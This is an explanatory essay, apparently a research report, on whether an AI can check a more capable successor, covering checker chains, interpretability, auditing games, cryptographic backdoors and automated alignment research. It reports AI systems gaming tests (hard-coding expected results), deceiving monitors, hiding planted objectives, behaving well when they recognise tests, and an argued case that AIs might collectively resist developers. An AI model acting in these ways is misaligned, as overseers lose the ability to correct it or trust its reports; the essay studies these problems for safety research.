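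More links make each gap smaller, which raises p, but they also add chances to fail. Suppose Guards and Houdinis gain equally from ability, a Guard starts 400 points ahead of an equally able Houdini in the game, and B is 400 points more able than A. With one link, A's head start as Guard cancels out B's greater ability, so A succeeds half the time. With two links of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time, so the chain succeeds 58 per cent of the time. With three links it succeeds 56 per cent of the time, so two is best. Without the head start, one link would succeed 9 per cent of the time and two links only 6 per cent.

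Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in general. If the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, a single step seems to be best. If it strongly favours the Guard, and both roles gain equally from ability, the best number of steps is roughly the ability gap multiplied by 2.3 and divided by 400, so a gap of 1,500 points needs about nine steps. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a certain range of gaps, and one step is best beyond it.

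The formula p^n assumes that the links fail independently, but this assumption matters relatively little. If all ten checkers had the same blind spot, they would tend to fail at the same time, and the chain would succeed more often than p^10. In the worst case, no two links ever fail at the same time and the risks add up, so a chain of ten links that each fail 0.1 per cent of the time would fail 1 per cent of the time. Independence matters far more when several checkers examine the same system. Three checkers that each miss 10 per cent of flaws would together miss 0.1 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10 per cent if they all missed the same flaws.

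The most important assumption is that no system deceives its checker. Researchers estimate p from tests, but a system that has learned what its checker misses could make the real value much lower, as happened to the judge of mathematics when it had no critic. If one link in a chain of ten succeeds only half the time, the whole chain succeeds at most half the time. A system that passes by deception also becomes the next checker, and it might approve others like itself.

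### An experiment that could settle the question

A checker's checkable gap is the largest difference in ability that it can handle at a required success rate. A long chain of checkers is promising only if this gap doesn't shrink too quickly as the checkers become more capable. If the first checker can handle a gap of 100 points and each later one can handle 90 per cent of the gap before it, the steps are 100, 90, 81 and so on. Their total stays below 1,000 points however long the chain is.

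The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted imply that the checkable gap grows with ability in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where Guards gain more from ability than Houdinis do, and shrinks in Backdoor Code. But their Houdinis were not trained against the Guards. The 2026 DeepMind study included such training, but with only one pair of models. The following experiment could combine the two approaches.

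1. Take eight or more models from one family, from weak to strong, and rate their general ability on tasks unrelated to checking.
2. Have a separate team make two versions of each. One behaves as intended, and the other has a planted fault that appears only in rare situations.
3. Train the faulty versions to get past the checkers.
4. Let every weaker model check every stronger one, with the best help available from critics and debate, but without knowing which version it has.
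5. For each checker, find the largest gap at which it still meets the required success rate, and plot this against the checker's ability.

If the line rises or stays level across several kinds of fault, that would be good evidence that chains can keep going. If it falls, developers could estimate where a chain would stall. Measuring a success rate of 99.9 per cent would take thousands of faulty systems for each pair, so the team would probably have to start with a lower standard, such as 90 per cent, and extrapolate. The result would also depend on how closely the planted faults resemble those that training produces by accident.

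## Can objectives be found inside models that are only partly understood?

Most of the checkers in the previous section judged a model by what it wrote. A could also look for the objective inside B, using interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model computes, so A would have to find the objective without understanding most of the network.

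### How much researchers can explain

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) took apart a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. B is about 15,000 times larger. Their method splits each table of weights into many simple pieces that add up to the original table. It looks for a split in which the model needs only a few pieces for any one input.

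The hard part is making sure that the other pieces really do nothing. Suppose the model's output on some input is 10, and one piece adds 5 to it while another subtracts 5. If researchers remove both pieces, the output is still 10, and they may conclude that neither matters. If they remove only one, the output becomes 5 or 15. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore have a program search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly idle pieces, and train the pieces until even that removal barely changes the model's output.

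Many of the pieces have a clear role. For example, two of them together detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the model handles words like "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing weights by hand. These results explain particular behaviours, but there is not yet a full account of how the model computes its output.

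For larger models, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in a model's memory as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might stand for "legal language" or "a question about France". *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses two measures of how much such features explain. Completeness is the share of the influence on each step that comes from known features rather than an unexplained remainder. Replacement is the share of whole paths, from input to output, that run only through known features. Replacement is the stricter measure, because if features carried 90 per cent of the influence at each of ten steps, only about 35 per cent of the paths would avoid the remainder. The remainder was substantial for the paper's ordinary autoencoder, which had a normalised error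 of 0.162, meaning that it missed roughly a sixth of the signal.

### Full or partial understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the new aim as work that researchers can test on today's models and that is relevant to a concrete safety goal.

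The team gives its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The error in sparse autoencoders "shows no signs of going away". When a researcher switches off one part of a network, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what that part was doing. Current models also reason at length and use tools over many turns, which adds to the computation that needs explaining. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it should have measured success at some task instead of the size of the error. When it did try tasks, the results were mixed. The team had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The features were more useful for discovering things that nobody was looking for.

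The team's main example comes from Anthropic and bears directly on A's problem. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that stood for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They understood very little about the rest of the model, and the pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders.

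*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defends the original aim. It argues that understanding a fault in a program lets someone predict when it will break again, which fixing it by trial and error does not. Deeper understanding is also more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's. As evidence of progress, the essay cites a 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour that needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while recent explanations of similar behaviours need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the recent work trains new models to be easy to explain, and that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures devised so far.

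One commenter argued that a person can't hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even one question perfectly would require an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. If researchers settle for a well-supported answer, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious programme and the pragmatic one. Another commenter defended the ambitious programme by warning that if developers train a model against the bad behaviour a partial method catches, the model may learn to evade the method, as the mathematics solver in the previous section learned to influence its judge. A deeper explanation would let developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade.

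A broader complaint in the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is that scientists like Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for, and that demanding quick results drives out such discoveries. The reply was that most progress comes in small steps. Neither side claims that anyone can currently explain a model of B's size fully, so for now A has to work with partial understanding.

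### Auditing games

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a system that might be hiding something. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* compares the problem to professional cycling, in which Lance Armstrong seemed unusually clean for years because he was so good at hiding his drug use. If a change in training leads to fewer signs of deception, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. The essay recommends training systems to deceive while they are still weak enough to study safely, so that researchers can test their methods on systems they know are deceptive.

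In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and had other researchers, who didn't know what it was, try to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score from a flawed scoring system without doing what its designers wanted. The model learned it partly from invented documents, and was then trained not to admit it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that later auditors have used, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model has had less training in what to conceal when it writes as the user.

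Success by three of the four teams is a good result for a method that explains so little of the network, but the game tested only one model. In another 2025 game, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that auditors who could only talk to the models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

AuditBench repeats the exercise on 56 models, with AI auditors in place of people.

1. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and gave it one of 14 behaviours. Examples are flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.
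2. For each behaviour, they taught half of the models with example conversations and half with 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour.
3. They then trained every model not to admit the behaviour. A milder method showed it only good examples of concealment, and a stronger one also penalised confessions.
4. An auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the model with the help of one extra tool and finished with ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 audits.

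| Extra tool | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Continuing a piece of plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

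The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without this helper, the first three techniques were no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the auditors hardly used them.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. The average success rate over all tools was 51.3 per cent for models taught with documents and given the milder training in concealment, but 22.2 per cent for those taught with conversations and given the stronger training. In that hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above that of ordinary conversation. Tools for inspecting the network's internals raised the rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in the easiest group, but on average lowered it slightly in every group with the stronger training.

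Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On the easiest group, ordinary conversation revealed this in 1 audit out of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because the auditor could use features about governance to decide what to ask. But two of the techniques that used a helper model revealed it in 15 out of 16 without examining the models' internals.

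In another case, the auditors had the evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditors still asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis. If so, A could gain a lot by repeating the audit. Ten audits that each succeeded 22 per cent of the time would find the behaviour at least once about 92 per cent of the time, if their failures were unrelated, and A would then have up to a hundred guesses to test.

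All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the auditors knew this. So the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model, and A needs to know that rate before it rejects B.

### What a system card infers

Developers already have to make the kind of judgment A has to make. They publish many of these judgments in system cards, which describe the tests a model went through before release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that a model works towards something its developers did not intend.

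Some of the evidence is behavioural. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran an automated audit covering roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside testers, including the research organisation METR, examined the model before release, and the company extended its tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that the testing still has limits. If B misbehaves in one conversation in a million, 2,000 ordinary conversations would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of showing it, so the scenarios have to resemble the rare situations in which B would misbehave.

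In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic makes the wider argument that severe, unnoticed misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and gives four reasons.

- Earlier Anthropic models give no sign of it.
- The company has also studied training processes designed to go wrong, and this experience suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
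- The tests before release would probably have shown it.

Together, these reasons support "very unlikely" only to the extent that they could fail separately. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, the fourth reason would be weaker, and if earlier models had done the same, the first would be too. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often or have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report therefore also relies on monitoring and other safeguards, which Anthropic considers somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such a model did exist.

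Interpretability has a supporting role in this kind of argument. In an earlier risk assessment, Anthropic cited exploratory interpretability work, along with exercises on deliberately misaligned models, to support the claim that its models could not undermine the tests. Such arguments also rely partly on comparison with earlier models. In July, Anthropic argued in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had judged very low, and that it showed no new worrying properties.

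A few weeks later, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low. It did so because of new uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a closer look inside a model.

A clean audit is reassuring only if the audit would probably have found a problem had there been one. An auditor might start from a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective and use an audit that raises no false alarms. A clean result then lowers that chance to about 1.5 per cent if the audit has the 87 per cent success rate of AuditBench's best tool on the easiest models, but only to about 8 per cent if it has the 22 per cent rate typical of the hardest. Nobody knows the success rate for objectives that arise by themselves in training.

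### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can hide a behaviour from every efficient test. Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

1. The developer trains an honest network and adds a component that contains the public key.
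2. For each input, the component reads certain inconspicuous details, such as the last digits of the numbers in an image, as a message and its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the system gives whatever output the developer wants. Otherwise it gives the honest network's output.

An efficient tester who can only try inputs cannot find one on which the honest and altered versions of a model differ, even with both versions to compare, because that would require forging a digital signature. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as nearly all modern cryptography does.

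A checker who could read the code would notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor without an extra component in some simple learning methods, where the developer picks certain weights at random and trains only the rest. A dishonest developer can instead pick those weights so that they contain a backdoor but look random to anyone without the key. If certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve, no efficient test can tell the altered network from one without a backdoor, even given all its weights and training data.

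An efficient checker that can't distinguish a backdoored network from an honest one must approve both or reject both, so a checker that never approves a backdoored network can't approve the honest one either. But the theorem assumes that someone plants the backdoor and keeps the key. Nothing in ordinary training would favour a signature check that nobody can use. The danger is greater if an untrusted AI system trains B. A's best defence would then be to control the training, including the random numbers, instead of testing the result. A could also change each input slightly before B processes it, which would spoil a signature hidden in the input's last digits but might make B less accurate.

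### The hardness of finding circuits

Even if no one is hiding anything, finding the part of a network responsible for a behaviour can take too long. Interpretability researchers call such a part a circuit if it can reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the network switched off. In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable in the worst case, assuming that P and NP differ. One of these is finding the smallest circuit that gives the right output on a single input. The search is harder still if the circuit must work on every input, because then even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Many versions remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

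Some weaker requirements are easy to meet, such as finding a circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without. If researchers switch off a million neurons one at a time, in any order, the behaviour is there at the start and gone at the end, so at some point switching off a single neuron destroys it. They can find such a point in about 20 tests by trying the halfway mark, then the middle of whichever half must contain the break, and so on. The neurons still on just before that point form the circuit, but hundreds of thousands of them may not matter.

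As with the halting problem, a worst-case result doesn't show that B is a hard case. A needs to know that nothing outside the circuit it has found can change what B aims at, whether or not that circuit is the smallest. For this, the difficulty of checking a circuit on every input matters more than the difficulty of finding a small one.

### Proofs that shorten with understanding

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues suggested a way to measure how well a network is understood without relying on whether an explanation feels right. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick out the largest of a few numbers. They compared 102 computer-assisted ways of proving that a network reaches a certain accuracy.

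If a network's input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the longest proof of its accuracy checks them all. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if it shows that only three of the numbers need to be considered at a time, checking 262,144 cases is enough. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. Among short proofs, those based on more faithful explanations proved an accuracy closer to the real one.

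Gross and colleagues also found the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks. An explanation leaves out many small effects with no visible pattern, and a short proof has to assume the worst case for all of them. Together, these worst cases can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful, just as simple ranges become too wide when a program adds a thousand numbers. The unexplained sixth of the signal in a sparse autoencoder would cause the same problem in a proof about B. Gross and colleagues also had an exact claim to prove, which A still lacks.

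### Planted objectives and objectives that arise in training

Auditors' success at finding planted behaviours may not carry over to the objectives that worry developers. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they taught their behaviours in a short burst of extra training, which changes a small part of the network's activity in ways that researchers can recognise. An objective that formed gradually over the whole of training could be spread much more widely. The planted behaviours also had short descriptions, since someone had to write them down before teaching them. An objective that nobody wrote down might not have a short description in A's concepts, and having one is among the conditions for trusting a known objective.

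Models taught with documents were easier to audit than models taught with conversations, which supports this concern. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80 per cent of the audits of models taught with documents, probably because those models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could reproduce them. A model that develops an objective because training happened to reward it will not have read such documents.

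In other ways, planted objectives may be harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, while a model that picked up a bad habit by accident may have had no training in hiding it. A backdoor protected by a signature is harder to find than anything ordinary training is likely to produce. Results on planted objectives therefore set neither a lower nor an upper limit on the difficulty of finding accidental ones.

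### What would settle the matter

The most informative test would be a blind audit of objectives that nobody planted, but it would be hard to know whether the auditors' answers were right. One possible way around this is to have the auditors predict the model's behaviour.

1. One team trains a set of models with realistic flaws in the scoring, such as rewards that a model can earn by pleasing a careless judge. The team doesn't choose what the models learn. It also trains some models with careful scoring.
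2. Separate auditors, who don't know which models are which, study them with different levels of access. Some can only talk to the models, while others can also read their weights.
3. For each model, the auditors state what it aims at and how it will act in a list of new situations, and they seal their answers. They may also say that they found nothing.
4. A third team puts the models in those situations, at a cost and on a scale that the auditors could not afford, and makes them hard to tell from real use.

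This would show how often auditors miss an objective, how often they report one that isn't there, and whether looking inside a model adds anything to talking to it. If auditors examined 30 models that turned out to have a bad objective and caught every one, they could be 95 per cent confident of catching at least nine in ten objectives of that kind.

An easier version would use a released model that turned out to behave badly in a way its developers had not foreseen. The developers could give a copy to auditors who have not heard about the incident. AuditBench is also a starting point, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the original Llama model already had. An auditor could therefore find a problem that nobody planted, although the benchmark would not count this as a success.

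Both versions can test only for objectives that affect a model's behavior in situations the researchers can stage. If a model would misbehave only once it had real power over its developers, the third team would record it as harmless, and an auditor who correctly identified the objective from the model's weights would lose points.

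## Is an AI better placed than humans to check its successor?

In most audits so far, people decided what to look for and judged the result, even when a model asked the questions. Developers may eventually leave the whole job to an AI, which could work faster and might know more about networks like itself. Whether it would do the job better than people depends on how many of its advantages remain when the successor is more capable.

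### What an AI can do that a person can't

Nobody can list the connections in their own brain or restore it to an earlier state. An AI with its developers' permission can open its own weight file and run and alter copies of itself. It can change one thing in a copy, put the same question to the copy and the original a thousand times, and compare the answers. It could also plant a fault in a copy to test whether its inspection methods detect it.

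An AI can also pass on its objective without describing it, because an exact copy of its weights has the same objective, whatever that is. Developers have to express what they want in instructions, examples or scores, any of which may leave something out. An AI can also improve itself in small steps, testing each one and undoing any that go wrong.

Much of this comes from access, which human developers also have. They hold B's weights and can run and alter copies of B. A person would write a program to examine B's trillion weights, since looking at one a second would take about 32,000 years, and A would write one too. A's advantage here is that it works faster and many copies of it can work at once.

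According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an AI may find another AI's mind easier to interpret than a human would, because the two might "think" in the same language. That would reduce the risk that the AI's concepts don't match its successor's. But it isn't clear that models understand even themselves, because the studies of self-prediction that Zhang and colleagues reviewed in 2026 conflict.

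Copying also has a limit, because an exact copy is no more capable than the original, and further training may change its objective along with its abilities. Developers could keep the weights unchanged and add tools, faster hardware or more copies, but a group of copies may not behave as one copy would. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

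### A chain of trusted systems

Few people expect an AI to approve a far more capable successor in one step. Buck Shlegeris, head of the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, has defended a chain of smaller steps instead. Developers build an AI they can trust that is only slightly stronger than they are, that AI builds a slightly stronger one it can trust, and so on. The argument has the form of mathematical induction. If the first system is trustworthy, and every trustworthy system can produce a trustworthy successor, then every system in the chain is trustworthy.

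Shlegeris also sees no strong argument that, if AI systems begin to plot against their developers, they will do so at about the level of ability that makes their plots dangerous. If plotting started earlier, developers could catch it in systems too weak to succeed. If it started later, they could get a great deal of safety research done first.

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, gives an example of such a chain. Developers trust an AI with research that would take an expert three months. That AI builds one for six-month projects, which builds one for year-long projects, and so on up to decades. Each system has to judge a successor whose projects are only somewhat longer than its own, and the labour available for checking grows with the amount of work to be checked. Clymer would trust the first system if it isn't faking good behaviour, looks competent and safe to people, and seems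 likely to stay as safe as it would if people were still involved.

People at the start of such a chain could not restrain the systems at the end, so they would depend entirely on trust passing down the chain. Critics of the proposal think all the difficulty lies in the first condition. As with partial interpretability methods, training a system not to have scheming thoughts may only teach it to hide them. Clymer suggests training against one detection tool and checking the result with another. Critics also doubt that experience with one link prepares a system for the next, since a method that stops a model from inventing facts does little to stop it from flattering people.

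The chance of success also shrinks with every link, as in the earlier calculation for chains of checkers, unless later systems repair earlier mistakes. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* expresses the hope that they will. Its "Basin of Good Deference" is a set of starting points from which each system makes the next one more trustworthy, much as a ball released anywhere in a bowl rolls towards the bottom. The first system then doesn't have to be perfect, but it must meet several conditions.

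- It isn't scheming, and it stays that way through the equivalent of decades of work.
- It does its honest best even on large, confusing tasks whose results nobody can check effectively.
- Its judgement in safety research and strategy is about as good as that of the best human experts.
- It can make successors safer fast enough to deal with dangers from elsewhere, such as rival AI projects.

Redwood Research recommends handing over to a system only slightly above the minimum ability for the job, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. This would lose little speed, since an AI at the level of a top expert might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person. The proposal puts the chance that a well-chosen first system would manage the risks at perhaps over 90 per cent, even with only a month or so available. But this estimate assumes that developers have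 already ruled out scheming and anything else that could make tests of behaviour badly misleading, so it leaves out much of what A has to find out about B.

### The link that can build but not align

The AI researcher Leo Gao has argued that a chain of AI systems, each aligning its successor, will break at some point. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the first system is about as trustworthy as today's models and that this is good enough. He expects the break to come later, when a system can build a more capable successor but cannot align it.

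Gao's reason is that progress in capability is easier to check than progress in alignment. To find out whether a system is superhuman, someone can ask it to earn a trillion dollars. It might cheat, but cheating on that scale would also take superhuman ability. No comparable request reveals whether a system is trustworthy, because a good deceiver would respond as a trustworthy system would, and systems get better at deceiving as they become more capable. A system trying to improve its successor therefore gets reliable feedback on capability but poor feedback on alignment.

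Gao acknowledges that capability is easy to check in extreme cases, but that companies routinely tune their models to benchmarks, so the scores can mislead. He also considers putting far more of the available labour into alignment, but more labour doesn't help a system that can't tell good alignment research from bad. A more promising remedy is to require a property that is stricter than alignment but easier to check. The checker that approves only programs whose last step doubles a whole number uses this approach to guarantee even outputs. Nobody has found such a property for a network like B.

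If an AI knew that it could not align its successor, it could refuse to build it, and the chain of successors would stop safely. The dangerous case is when the AI is confident that it can align its successor but is wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if no system is scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI estimates the chance that the next is a schemer.

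An estimate of a successor's safety rests on indirect evidence, because nobody can give a possibly dangerous system real power just to see what it does. Someone has to judge how much an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model reveals about the successor, and people often get such judgments wrong. An AI trained on their judgments learns to repeat the mistakes they don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, as they did for the nineteenth-century theory that light travels through an invisible ether. Here, people might discover the mistake only after the successor was in use.

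### An AI that refuses to improve itself

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2024) draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same difficulty. Salib argues that a more capable system with the wrong objective would threaten an AI maker as well as human ones, so an AI that understood this would decline to build a more capable system until it knew how to align it.

Salib uses two paper-clip machines to explain why an AI could not avoid the danger just by giving its successor the same scoring function, the rule that rewarded the AI in training. If the rule rewards each machine for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same metal, and the newer machine is the stronger competitor. If they share a single score, they can still learn different aims. The old machine made its clips by bending wire and may have learned to value bending. The new one may discover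 that casting is faster and come to value casting. It makes more clips, but by the old machine's values it wastes metal.

This has happened on a small scale. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a simulated world that always had more chests than keys. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every available key before opening the last chest. The spare keys were worthless, but the AI had learned to value keys. A's scoring function may be easy to copy, but A's objective lies somewhere in its weights, and A may not know what that objective is.

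Exact copies would share their objective, but Salib thinks this objective would often refer to the machine itself. Two copies that each want to bend as much metal as possible themselves would be rivals. He made a similar point about self-modification in replies on the AI Alignment Forum, posting as petersalib. Unless an AI understands its own network well enough to monitor the relevant weights, rewriting its own code may give it new goals, which the new version would want to keep.

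Salib then compares three abilities: improving oneself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved system. He argues that seeing the danger is the easiest and aligning the hardest, so an AI would probably learn to see the danger first and to align the improved system last. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at around human level if the AIs get to decide.

But developers may not let AIs act on their preferences. An AI that follows instructions will help train its successor when told to. People also see the danger, yet they keep building more capable systems, partly because their rivals do. Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than people do and resist collectively, which is unlikely to reassure developers. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* predicts instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because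 being smarter helps with almost any aim, though the changes may not be ones people would like.

A's self-interest would lead it to check B against A's own objective, but developers want B to have the objective they intended. If A's objective is slightly wrong, even a perfect check would pass the error on to B.

If developers tried to align A and failed, A may fail to align B for the same reasons, particularly if it has to work in secret. One reply is that A's existence shows that training can produce aims like A's, so similar training might produce them again. This is plausible for aims that many kinds of training would encourage, such as gaining resources. But an AI with an unusual aim, such as wanting all chimpanzees to have six fingers on one hand, could not count on its successor sharing it. An AI that cared only about its own rewards would also gain nothing from a successor that cared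 only about the successor's own rewards.

### Which limits apply to which checker

The earlier limits don't clearly favour either kind of checker.

| Limit | Human checker | AI checker |
|---|---|---|
| No program can decide a semantic property for every program | Applies unless people can do something that no program can | Applies |
| There are too many inputs to try them all | Applies | Applies, though an AI can try more of them |
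| Löb's theorem | Applies only to someone who accepts nothing but proofs in one fixed theory | Applies only if A works that way and B reasons in the same theory or a stronger one |
| B does the opposite of what the checker predicts | B can't run a person, but might learn to predict one | B can run A exactly if it gets A's program and inputs |
| The checker's concepts don't match B's | Likely | Perhaps less likely if A and B had similar training |
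| The checker makes the same mistakes as B | Less likely | More likely if A and B had similar training |

The impossibility proofs apply about equally to people and programs. An AI is easier to defeat in one way, because its successor can hold an exact copy of it. The last two rows matter most in practice. The more similar A is to B, the more easily A may understand B, but the more likely it is to share B's blind spots.

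### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct test so far of whether AI can make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models. The problems included deception, flattery, invented facts, power-seeking and obeying disguised harmful requests.

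1. Four agents surveyed the published research on a problem. Five more then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.
2. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
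4. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, averaged so that failing to improve on any one test brought the total to zero. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. These methods also helped on another test the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one test to improve on, their methods did not carry over to other tests.

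For comparison, 28 people with experience of safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average, though the agents' method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The people also had to submit their ideas without testing them, whereas the agents tested about 150 methods per problem and kept the highest score, which will have been partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't regard this as a direct comparison.

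Another experiment came closer to A's situation. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its usual alignment training. The two models score 156 and 158 on an index of general ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any set that made the model better at recognising tests.

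These results are strong, but they cover the part of the job that Gao expects to go well. People had chosen the ten problems and validated the tests, so the agents always knew what counted as success. A, however, has to find out whether B has a problem that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach, and they did not test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

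A program that searched for cheating found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents tried to mislead the monitor or built training data that imitated the tests. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the program relied on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, to confirm each case.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

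In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how similar language models' mistakes are. If two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 per cent of the questions. If they agree on 95 per cent, they share many of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to its own, and that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A might therefore approve B partly because B is wrong about the same things.

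They also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker one when the two knew different things, so similarity is a disadvantage in training too.

Bowkis and colleagues describe how shared mistakes could make a safety assessment overconfident. Suppose that A initially thinks B is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then collects ten results, each twice as likely if B is safe as if it is unsafe. If the results are independent, the odds that B is safe become 1,024 to 1, and A can be 99.9 per cent sure. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single result, in which case A should be only 67 per cent sure. The conclusion could therefore be badly overconfident even if every individual result were correct. Such overconfidence is more likely when AI researchers share weights and training data, and when they can produce so many studies.

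Anthropic's agents also tended to choose similar methods. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own answers with the flattery removed, and on power-seeking, 95 per cent used the same broad family of techniques. Five such agents therefore don't provide five independent opinions. People also share mistakes, but they are less likely to share B's. Developers could get some of the same benefit by having another company's model check B, though less if capable models' mistakes are becoming more alike.

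### What would separate the two cases

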